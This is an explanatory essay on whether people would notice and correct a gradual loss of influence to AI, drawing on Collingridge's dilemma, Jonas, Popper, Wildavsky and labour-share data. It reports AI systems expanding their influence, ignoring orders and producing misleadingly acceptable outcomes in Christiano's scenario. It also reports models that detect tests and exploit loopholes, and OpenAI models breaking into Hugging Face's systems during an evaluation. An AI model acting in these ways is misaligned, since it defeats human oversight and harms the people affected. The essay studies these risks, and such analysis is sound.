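The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described a loss of control that even experts might not recognise, in *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, which may differ from what they want. In this scenario, people do get richer for a while, and intellectual elites are unsure whether things are going well. The forces taking control away from humans look much like familiar problems, such as companies lobbying against the public interest. Christiano also described AI systems that try to expand their own influence. People could then lose control more abruptly, for instance when military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

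In the discussion below the post, Christiano imagined people training AI to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. The videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and the facts that revealed the problem might be too complicated for humans to understand. The last chance to change course might also be brief. He suggested that an open takeover might follow about a year after things went wrong.

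The researcher Carl Shulman replied that such a halfway state would be unstable. He argued that if people had reasonably well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to undo it, in his view, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

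Shulman's reply is less effective against Kulveit and colleagues, because they expect trouble even if every AI system does what its owner asks. A company's AI could follow its instructions perfectly and still put the company's employees out of work. But well-aligned AI might help people foresee the danger and reach agreements, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Much depends on whether people with such help could agree before competition took away their influence.

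Reversing course would get harder over time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people would eventually be unable to take back the work they had delegated to AI, because they would have no other way to get it done and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. People could lack an alternative even if no AI system resisted. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it, so some of the people needed for a return to human work might never be trained.

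### Labour's share of income

The share of national income that goes to workers is an obvious indicator to watch, because it should fall if AI is replacing human work. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. In December 2026, Justin Lahart reported in *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* (Hindustan Times) that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The year was on track to be the first below half since 1929.

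The ten-point gap mainly reflects different definitions of labour income, not a sudden fall in labour's share, since gross domestic income and GDP are equal in theory. The 49.6% covers only employees' pay and benefits. The 60% comes from the Penn World Table, an international dataset that also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Lahart gives a peak of about 58% in 1970, which suggests a fall of roughly eight points over 56 years.

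The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes another measure. It fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). These figures also change after publication. In May the bureau reported 54.1% for the first quarter, according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, but it revised this to 53.7% in its next report. That revision is half as large as the fall from the first quarter to the second.

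Both current measures show the decline, but it began in the 1970s, long before modern AI. Economists attribute it to several causes, including cheaper computing, globalisation, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of a few very productive companies. Some of the decline is an accounting effect, because official statistics count the income of many partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit.

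AI may have contributed to the sharper fall in labour's share in recent years. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told Lahart that AI can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do, so it could lower labour's share even without reducing employment. The AI construction boom could also lower labour's share before AI replaces many workers, because it has raised profits at technology companies, which employ relatively few people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart in the previous year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

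Even a fall in labour's share of income caused entirely by AI would not show that humans as a group had lost influence. Profits still go to human shareholders, including many workers with retirement accounts, so the share mainly measures how income is divided among people. Workers could also become richer as their share fell. If output doubled while labour's share dropped from 60% to 40%, workers' total pay would rise by a third. A steady share would not prove that people had kept their influence either, since companies might pay managers well to approve decisions that AI had effectively made.

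Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create themselves. These measures would show more directly who is in control, but nobody knows what level of any of them should cause alarm.

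The reaction to the labour-share figures is some evidence that a loss of influence would not go completely unnoticed. The record low made the news within days. Lahart wrote that pay rises below inflation had added to the discontent behind the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections. American voters in 2026 could still notice an economic grievance and punish politicians for it.

### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

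AI companies' safety tests are mostly designed to find dangers other than people losing influence to AI. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), leading developers typically base their assessments on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. A model could pass all of these tests and still gradually replace people in important roles.

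Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment on a smaller scale, in people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the paper, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered in this sense.

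Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user might ask Claude to decide whether her partner is a bad person, or to write every message she sends him. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

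Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 cases. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% in those about software development.

Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and most of these users continued to hold them. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it because it did not sound like them. The true rates may be higher, since people who regret something do not always come back to tell Claude.

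The researchers studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from around June 2025. The reason is unclear. Better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users may have complained about those less, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

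None of this measures gradual disempowerment directly. A person could think clearly, act on her own values and still have no influence over an economy run by AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection, which their study did not test. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it.

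The paper found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of those users already regretted what they had done. Ratings therefore served as a warning mainly when people had recognised the harm themselves. The high ratings do not show that users liked the disempowering part, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

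Developers use human preferences to train AI assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model used in this training, which predicts the answers people will favour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the model choose the best. On these prompts, selecting answers with the model barely changed how often they were disempowering.

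## The case that knowledge of harm arrives when control has become hard

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will understand what they have lost to AI only after losing the means to get it back. David Collingridge described a similar problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time those effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

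Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or the car's effects on social life. Later generations could see all of these but found them hard to change.

People did complain about motor cars in 1908. In a House of Lords debate that July, recorded in Hansard (1908), one speaker mentioned an enormous number of accidents and said that dust was inherent to the use of any kind of motor car. Accidents remained a serious problem, but the dust largely disappeared once roads were sealed. Neither complaint would have led a legislator to worry about leaded petrol, so people can hear many warnings about a new technology and still not learn of the harms that will matter most.

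### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge's term for what happens later is entrenchment. Other technologies, investments and interests grow around a technology, so changing it means changing them too.

Lead in petrol shows how control becomes hard. Adding a lead compound raises petrol's octane rating, which lets engines compress the fuel more and perform better. Carmakers built high-compression engines because the fuel was available, and refiners kept supplying the fuel because the cars needed it. A British transport minister explained in a written answer that high-octane petrol becomes steadily harder and more expensive to make as refiners remove the lead, and that below a certain lead content it makes sense to use lower-compression engines instead (Hansard, 1978).

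Before leaded petrol became standard, a government that wanted lead-free petrol would only have had to steer the industry towards another fuel or a weaker engine. By 1978 it had to deal with refineries, engine factories and millions of cars already on the road. Nobody had to plan this dependence on lead, because each company designed its products around what the others sold.

Entrenchment makes the timing condition, N + L < R, harder to meet, because L grows while people wait. Suppose phasing out a product takes one year at first, plus six months for every year it has been in use, and the damage becomes irreversible in year 20. If the phase-out always took one year, people could recognise the harm as late as year 18 and still finish in time. With entrenchment, a phase-out that starts in year 12 takes seven years and ends in year 19, just in time. If people recognise the harm in year 13, they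 finish half a year too late.

Entrenchment can also delay recognition of harm. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), point out that most people who cite the dilemma overlook what Collingridge wrote about competition and dogmatism. Rival companies or countries may put all their effort into improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. Experts at large organisations tend to be too optimistic about the technologies those organisations favour. In the 1930s, for example, one scientist, Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine the wrong limit for safe exposure.

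The same can happen in fisheries, according to research by Donald Ludwig and colleagues that Parson describes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can sustainably catch, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, and people overfish despite laws meant to prevent it. Evidence of harm may therefore accumulate for years before it changes the official view.

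Countries that adopt a technology late have an advantage. *Momentum*, an essay on large technical systems, observes that Western governments usually regulated such systems after they had grown, whereas developing countries can study the results elsewhere before committing. The advantage holds only if some countries are far enough behind to learn from the others, and if the early adopters' mistakes stay within their borders.

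### Choosing what people can correct

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes. Many people have tried to escape it through better forecasts, and some still do. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), for example, suggests predicting as early as possible which futures a technology might lead to, with and without regulation. Collingridge thought forecasting was hopeless for a truly new technology. He argued that people at this stage cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign a probability to each, as decision theorists usually do.

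Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove their theories right but can learn by finding errors in them. He advised people to assume that any decision about a new technology may be mistaken and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision easy to correct if people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little harm while it lasts.

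Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies: a long lead time, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Collingridge and Margetts argued that large government computing projects can also be inflexible, using the computerisation of Britain's social security system as their example.

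Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England, does badly on every criterion. *Why British nuclear flopped* reports that it will have taken at least 13 years to build and run £17 billion over budget. If building it was a mistake, perhaps because something cheaper became available, the owners might not find out until most of the money was gone. The investment earns nothing until the plant opens, and closing the plant after it has run would leave radioactive waste.

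Wind farms and batteries come in smaller units than nuclear stations. Suppose a country expects to need more electricity in twelve years. It can spend £2 billion a year on one nuclear station that opens in year 12, or on a series of wind and battery projects that take a year each. After four years and £8 billion, it learns that demand has stopped growing. If it chose nuclear, it can cancel the station and get no electricity for its money, or spend another £16 billion on electricity it does not need. If it chose wind and batteries, it has four working projects and need not order more.

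The flexible option also has drawbacks. LSE Business Review's *The promise, peril and pragmatism of Britain's nuclear renaissance* (2025) notes that wind and solar power need backup, particularly on dark, still winter days, though storage and flexible demand might provide it without the long lead times of nuclear projects. Britain regularly built its early reactors in under five years, so long lead times are not inherent to nuclear technology, and some of Hinkley Point C's inflexibility must come from the way Britain now approves and builds reactors.

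The country in the example also discovers its mistake, which might not happen in practice. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners build ample capacity because they fear blackouts more than surplus. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful. Demand rises as forecast, so the forecast looks right, and nobody learns that the country could have managed with much less.

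Small units do not guarantee that people can correct a whole system either. A car is small and cheap compared with a power station, and its owner can replace it within weeks. Yet the car is Collingridge's main example of a technology that escaped control, because roads, suburbs, refineries and jobs grew up around hundreds of millions of them. Anyone applying his criteria has to consider the system that would exist if the technology succeeded, which requires some of the foresight he wanted to do without.

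### How much to pay for correctability

Croy makes the related objection that Collingridge, who admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, gave no way to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, or of the pollution itself. Future mistakes might be rare or trivial, and then the money spent on being able to correct them would be wasted. Croy adds that complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer one path over another, so people might as well choose at random.

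Collingridge's partial answer, which Croy quotes, is that people can judge how flexible a system is by examining the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. An engineer who sees that one design takes twelve years to build and another takes one can rank their flexibility, and choose the more flexible design if they cost about the same. But Croy is right that deciding whether flexibility is worth an extra billion pounds requires at least a rough idea of how bad the mistakes could be.

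Croy points out that people could forecast the effects of electric cars in 1990 much better than anyone could forecast those of petrol cars in 1908. He recommends that developers always pursue some correctable options, but he doesn't require every technology to be correctable. This is less demanding than Collingridge's policy, but it helps only if the correctable options survive competition with the rest.

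Mistakes can also become rarer without becoming easier to correct. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as a prime example of his dilemma, but Parson counts its safety record as a success. Operators cannot predict every way a reactor might fail, so they add several layers of protection, and people fear an accident enough to accept strict rules. Parson puts the projected radiation deaths among the public at zero for Three Mile Island and approximately zero for Fukushima, where the evacuation killed about fifty people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths. He cites an estimate that coal power in the United States caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone.

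This is evidence that people can make an inflexible technology safe to operate. It is weaker evidence about the worst accidents because, as Parson acknowledges, a few decades may be too short to observe very rare ones. It also has no bearing on Collingridge's economic argument, because even a perfectly safe power station can be unnecessary.

### What the dilemma takes for granted

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) argues that the dilemma depends on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The first is that technologies develop in a line from research to market, with an early stage and a late one, though Collingridge was vague about when each begins. The second is that only factual predictions of consequences count as relevant knowledge. The third is that a controller, such as a government, stands outside the technology and steers it.

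Liebert and Schmidt think all three assumptions have become doubtful. Much research now has a practical purpose from the start, so people can question that purpose before anyone knows the effects, and researchers can change the direction of the work from within. This is useful when the purpose is the problem, as it might be with a weapon. It would not have helped with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which deplete the ozone layer, because keeping food cold is a good purpose and chemists discovered the damage only in the 1970s.

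The doubt about whether an outside controller exists is more serious, because it makes the dilemma worse. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that the book never mentions an architect. People and institutions hold different kinds of power over AI and may have little incentive to use it for a common end, so even a technology that would be easy to change may go unchanged.

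Parson instead questions how often people are ignorant at the start. A new technology can pose familiar dangers. If a new factory process releases a pollutant that scientists already understand, regulators can predict much of the harm before anyone builds the factory. Parson thinks most successes in managing environmental and safety risks over forty years were of this kind. Even then, control usually lagged behind the damage before catching up, so he counts these cases as successes only if nature does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

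He found more delay and conflict when the harm came about in a new way, as with CFCs. Risks were also hard to manage when they depended mainly on how people responded to a technology, as with smartphones, or when a single name covered many different activities, as he says "AI" does. The scenarios of Bostrom and of Kulveit and colleagues also depend on social responses, in particular on what competition rewards, so the record with familiar pollutants gives little reassurance about them.

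For these harder risks, Parson recommends taking more speculative evidence seriously, imposing some controls earlier, and making those controls easy to tighten or loosen. He would also delegate more decisions to technical experts, though he accepts that this raises problems of democratic accountability. Genus and Stirling instead want to give more power to the people a technology affects. They share Collingridge's suspicion of experts, which the history of lead gives some support to.

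Collingridge wanted trial-and-error learning to involve separate groups that shared power and each held a veto. A veto could stop a bad project before it starts, but a group could also use one to block a later correction. Genus and Stirling concede that he never explained how to identify the affected groups or ensure that they had any influence. In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann rejects the search for a solution altogether because it treats the future as something people can design.

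### Jonas and the priority of bad prognoses

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that because people lack foresight, they should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one when they disagree about the distant effects of a powerful technology.

Jonas thought people should treat a possible catastrophe as if it were certain when the existence or essential nature of humanity is at stake. He gave three reasons. Evolution works in small steps and can tolerate many failures, but modern technology takes large steps quickly, and a large step can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. Technical change is also cumulative. People take the first step freely, but it creates conditions that push them into the next, until the development goes beyond what those who began it wanted. Jonas concluded that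 people have a particular duty to be vigilant at the beginning. Finally, a person may gamble with her own interests, but nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence or essential nature in the hope of improving things.

Jonas's account of momentum is close to Collingridge's account of entrenchment, but their advice differs. Collingridge would let people try a new technology as long as they could reverse the decision, while Jonas would forbid a technology that might destroy humanity, however promising.

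A common objection is that every course of action has some bad prognosis. A country that rejects nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal, which also kills people. A rule against every option with a bad prognosis would forbid nuclear power, coal and doing nothing.

Jonas can answer this version of the objection. His rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, so neither an ordinary meltdown nor coal smoke would trigger it. It also applies to risking catastrophe for a hoped-for benefit, and he allowed that people might take extreme risks to avert a supreme evil.

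The objection is much stronger when both options could end in existential catastrophe. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, might save humanity from gradually evolving away from what it values, or it might oppress humanity permanently. Jonas's rule of giving bad prognoses priority over good ones doesn't settle whether to create one, because both choices have a terrible prognosis.

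Such conflicts would be common if a bare possibility of disaster were enough to trigger Jonas's rule. Before physicists ran new particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts thought the risk of destroying the Earth deserved serious assessment, while others called it extremely implausible or impossible. Taken literally, the rule would have forbidden the experiments. But someone could equally imagine that humanity will one day need their results to prevent another disaster. To avoid these conflicts, the rule needs a threshold of plausibility, so people have to estimate probabilities after all.

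A narrower version of the argument holds despite the objection. If people can easily reverse a delay but not a launch, they have good reason to give the bad prognosis extra weight before launching. Economists have worked this out formally. That reason disappears when delay would itself do permanent damage.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Collingridge's problem called the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

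Collingridge was mainly concerned that technologies become entrenched, but the rules that govern them can too. A company that has built its business around complying with a badly designed rule may defend it, much as carmakers came to depend on leaded petrol. Waiting could also make control impossible, not just harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier formulation of the dilemma, in which a sudden leap in capabilities could leave no way to mitigate the risks.

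AI has had little time to become entrenched, but it has spread faster than the personal computer did. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

In 2025 several AI developers acted on incomplete evidence. They could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices to make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. This resembles Jonas's priority for the bad prognosis, and it meets Collingridge's criteria fairly well because a developer can easily remove an unnecessary safeguard later. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download would be much harder to correct, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

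This approach relies on tests that reveal what a model can do, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become harder to test reliably before release. More models can detect when they are being tested, and more exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability. Collingridge assumed that people would understand a technology better as it matured, but the AI systems that people most need to understand may be the hardest to test.

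Evidence can still arrive suddenly. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said that the three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the attack, but the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, warned that this does not prove that people can reliably control such agents. The panel left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

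## The case that societies notice harm and correct it

Collingridge adopted Karl Popper's idea that people learn by finding their mistakes, and concluded that they should avoid technologies that are hard to correct. Other writers have drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the same idea. They accept that people rarely foresee which technologies will do harm, but they think free societies are good at noticing and correcting harm once it happens.

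### Small steps and visible mistakes

In the 1940s Popper argued that reformers should change one institution at a time, watch what happens and adjust. He called this "piecemeal social engineering" and contrasted it with utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he preferred the piecemeal approach partly because the effects of small changes are easier to identify. A government that changes only its unemployment insurance can see fairly clearly what the change did. If it reorganises farms, factories and schools in the same years, nobody can work out which reform caused which result.

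People must also be free to report the mistakes. Popper thought planners with a blueprint would need so much power to carry it out that they would silence their critics and so lose the information they needed. He valued democracy mainly because voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, whether or not the majority is wise.

The Soviet economy had little of this feedback. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, recounts that planners measured success by how much raw material factories used, so workers made chandeliers heavier and heavier until they were at risk of tearing loose from the ceiling. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained about this in 1957, but his remedy was for the central planners to set prices too.

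Popper also wanted policy to fight misery instead of pursuing happiness, partly because people agree more easily that poverty and disease are bad than they do about the ideal life. His reasoning is plausible for smog or unemployment, but it helps less with Bostrom's whimper, which might not make anyone miserable.

Alexander shares Popper's distrust of total plans but thinks small steps can get stuck. A hiker who only ever walks uphill will end up on the nearest hilltop, even if a much higher one is across the valley. A city built around cars might be better off with trains and denser housing, but closing a road before the trains exist makes traffic worse, so a reformer who judged each step separately would reopen it. Alexander would rather tackle connected problems together, without trying to rebuild everything.

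It can also be hard to tell which kind of change is under way. When Popper wrote his main political books, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, partly because outsiders did not yet know how badly they had gone. New technologies are similarly hard to judge, because buyers can evaluate each small purchase but nobody tests the combined effect of a billion purchases beforehand.

### Preparing for surprises

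The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) applied similar reasoning to dangerous technologies in *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He attacked the rule that nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against harm, and thought the steam engine would never have met that standard. First models are rarely reliable. People make them safer by using them and fixing what goes wrong, so they find fewer errors if they try fewer things.

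Wildavsky argues that trials help people discover harm sooner, which reduces N in the timing condition N + L < R. But the same trials can make L longer, because a widely adopted technology also becomes entrenched.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, a strategy of preventing particular dangers before they occur, with resilience, the ability to recover from whatever does occur and learn from it. In an article for the economics website Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write that to anticipate a danger, people have to know what the harm would be, how probable it is and what would prevent it without making matters worse. To be resilient, they write, people need resources that are useful in almost any emergency, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and capable organisations.

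Suppose experts have imagined 50 dangers that seem equally likely, and exactly one of them will happen and do £100 billion of damage. The government can afford either to prevent any ten of them or to build emergency services that would halve the damage from whichever one occurs. Prevention has a one-in-five chance of covering the right danger, so the expected damage is £80 billion, compared with £50 billion with the emergency services. If research cut the list to 15, preventing ten would reduce the expected damage to about £33 billion, and prevention would be the better choice.

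Katzman (1988) took a similar view in a review of *Searching for Safety* in the Cato Journal. He thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and that a general ability to respond might be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones.

Wildavsky's main evidence was that rich, technologically adventurous societies have become much safer. According to the Econlib article, the share of Americans dying from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88% between the start of the twentieth century and 2003, and infant mortality fell from 140 per 1,000 births in 1900 to 7 in 2002. The figures do not measure how much of these large gains came from trial and error, and they leave out dangers that have not yet materialised. Katzman, who largely agreed with Wildavsky, noted that pessimists might say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons, genetically engineered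 microorganisms and CFCs.

Wildavsky proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and relying on resilience to deal with the rest as they came. For energy, he recommended a variety of sources, so that one could fail without the others failing too, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. He also thought excessive caution could make disasters worse. If precautions became so expensive that only large organisations could afford them, many people would depend on a few similar systems, and an unexpected fault could do far more damage.

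The emergency services in the example would be useless against a danger that killed everyone. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) recognised this kind of exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, writing that if the slightest error could spread through the system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. To use this exception, however, people have to know which difficulties those are, and Wildavsky's case for resilience rests on the claim, quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, that they "cannot tell in advance" which hypothetical dangers will turn out to be real. Some dangers are easy to classify, since people know without a trial that recovering from a nuclear war would be hard, but the slow losses that worry Bostrom are much harder.

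### The case against control in advance

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, made a similar case about newer technologies in a 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front. He argued that "anticipatory" or "upstream" governance is usually the precautionary principle under another name. He defines that principle as the belief that governments should restrict innovations until developers can prove them harmless. Thierer complained that its supporters seldom explain what rules they want, and that the rules they do propose address hypothetical harms. The Wildavskys add that supporters of the principle assume regulation will do less damage than the technology, when they ought to prove it.

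Thierer treats the Collingridge dilemma as an argument for this kind of early control. Some scholars do use it that way, but Collingridge himself wanted decisions that were easy to reverse, which is closer to Wildavsky's position than to the precautionary principle.

Thierer calls himself a "soft" technological determinist, meaning that he thinks technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. He thinks people adapt to a new technology, improve it and "muddle through". His later book, *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, describes how they experiment and absorb new institutions and values until they reach a new equilibrium.

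This fairly describes how people have lived with many inventions, but adapting to a harm is different from correcting it. People who grow used to constant surveillance are still under surveillance, and if their values change too, they may stop regarding it as a harm. Thierer also cites the legal scholar Konstantinos Stylianou, who expects technology to keep changing faster than the law. Correction would then depend more on customers, social norms and voluntary standards, which may be too weak to change something as entrenched as leaded petrol.

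### What gradual AI scenarios leave out

Wildavsky and Thierer mostly discuss how people learn from harm, while Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, is more interested in how they fight back. On that basis, he objected in August 2026 that gradual AI scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Feedback can also reduce harm, as when workers who lose their jobs vote for restrictions that slow further job losses.

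Jedlička names several social mechanisms that could change the course of AI. One is interpretation, because people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast that AI will take away people's influence could instead prevent what it predicts, by frightening people into action.

People who interpret a technology as harmful can then mobilise against it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar mobilisation in Hollywood writers' demands for rules on AI, and notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. But he also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a rival bloc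 to defend it.

Early decisions can have lasting effects, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict between railway companies over how far apart the rails should be. Jedlička thinks choices about AI models' training data and whether to release their weights could be similarly hard to undo. He also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way, because institutions differ between countries. The European Union might cushion job losses through its welfare systems, and China can control deployment more tightly.

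The remaining mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children within days formed strong bonds with robots that could not speak. People who grow up attached to AI might defend it. Others might feel that AI restricts their freedom and resist it, a response psychologists call reactance.

He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI provoke a response strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, and could even prevent it.

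Only some of these mechanisms would correct harm. Early decisions that are hard to reverse, emotional attachment and a bloc of AI supporters could help entrench it. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the Luddites and Swing rioters often had little lasting direct effect. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier traps might not escape one set by a more intelligent AI. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence without resisting. It doesn't establish whether resistance would succeed, because he doesn't work out when each mechanism would be decisive.

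Kulveit and colleagues say more about resistance than this criticism suggests. They argue that protest would lose its force as AI replaced workers and soldiers, so the disagreement is partly about whether people would resist early enough.

### The data centre votes

American voters recently resisted data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about them and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that only another public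 vote can reverse it.

Money did not decide these contests. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the results suggest that companies cannot always overcome public opposition by spending more.

But the voters' reasons were mostly utility bills, water and pollution, so the votes are not evidence that people had noticed a loss of human influence or feared an AI catastrophe. In Ohio, where 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, the pollster Keith Durkin cited electricity bills and the vulnerability of the grid, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A developer that built its own power supply and used little water might win over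 many of these voters, while AI continued to replace workers.

People can slow a harmful course even when they act for unrelated reasons. If voters who wanted cheaper electricity blocked enough data centres, AI companies would have less computing power. The effect so far is small. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. Many of the November measures apply only to large centres or for a limited period, and state laws often protect approved projects. The limits could even benefit the owners of existing centres by reducing new competition.

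Data centres are also unusually easy to resist. Each one is in a particular place, has neighbours who bear some of the burden, and needs permits that local people can influence. Local people don't get a similar vote on whether a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan.

### Whether smaller failures can teach enough

All these versions of the case for correction face Bostrom's objection that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. The best reply is that smaller failures and near misses usually come first. The Three Mile Island reactor overheated and released radioactive gas, but far worse accidents are possible at a nuclear plant, and engineers could study what had gone wrong.

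Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked whether luck or deliberate protection explained why risky civilian technologies had produced close calls but no catastrophe in the United States. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, they examined toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. The last two differ from a reactor accident because the damage builds up slowly across the whole planet. People may be able to measure such damage early, but they don't get a small, self-contained example of it.

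The number of serious incidents people can expect to learn from depends on how likely each one is to be terminal. If that chance is 1% and the incidents are independent, people have about a 90% chance of surviving ten and learning from each. At 20%, their chance of surviving ten falls to about 11%. If people survive the first few incidents, learning improves these odds as long as it makes later ones less dangerous.

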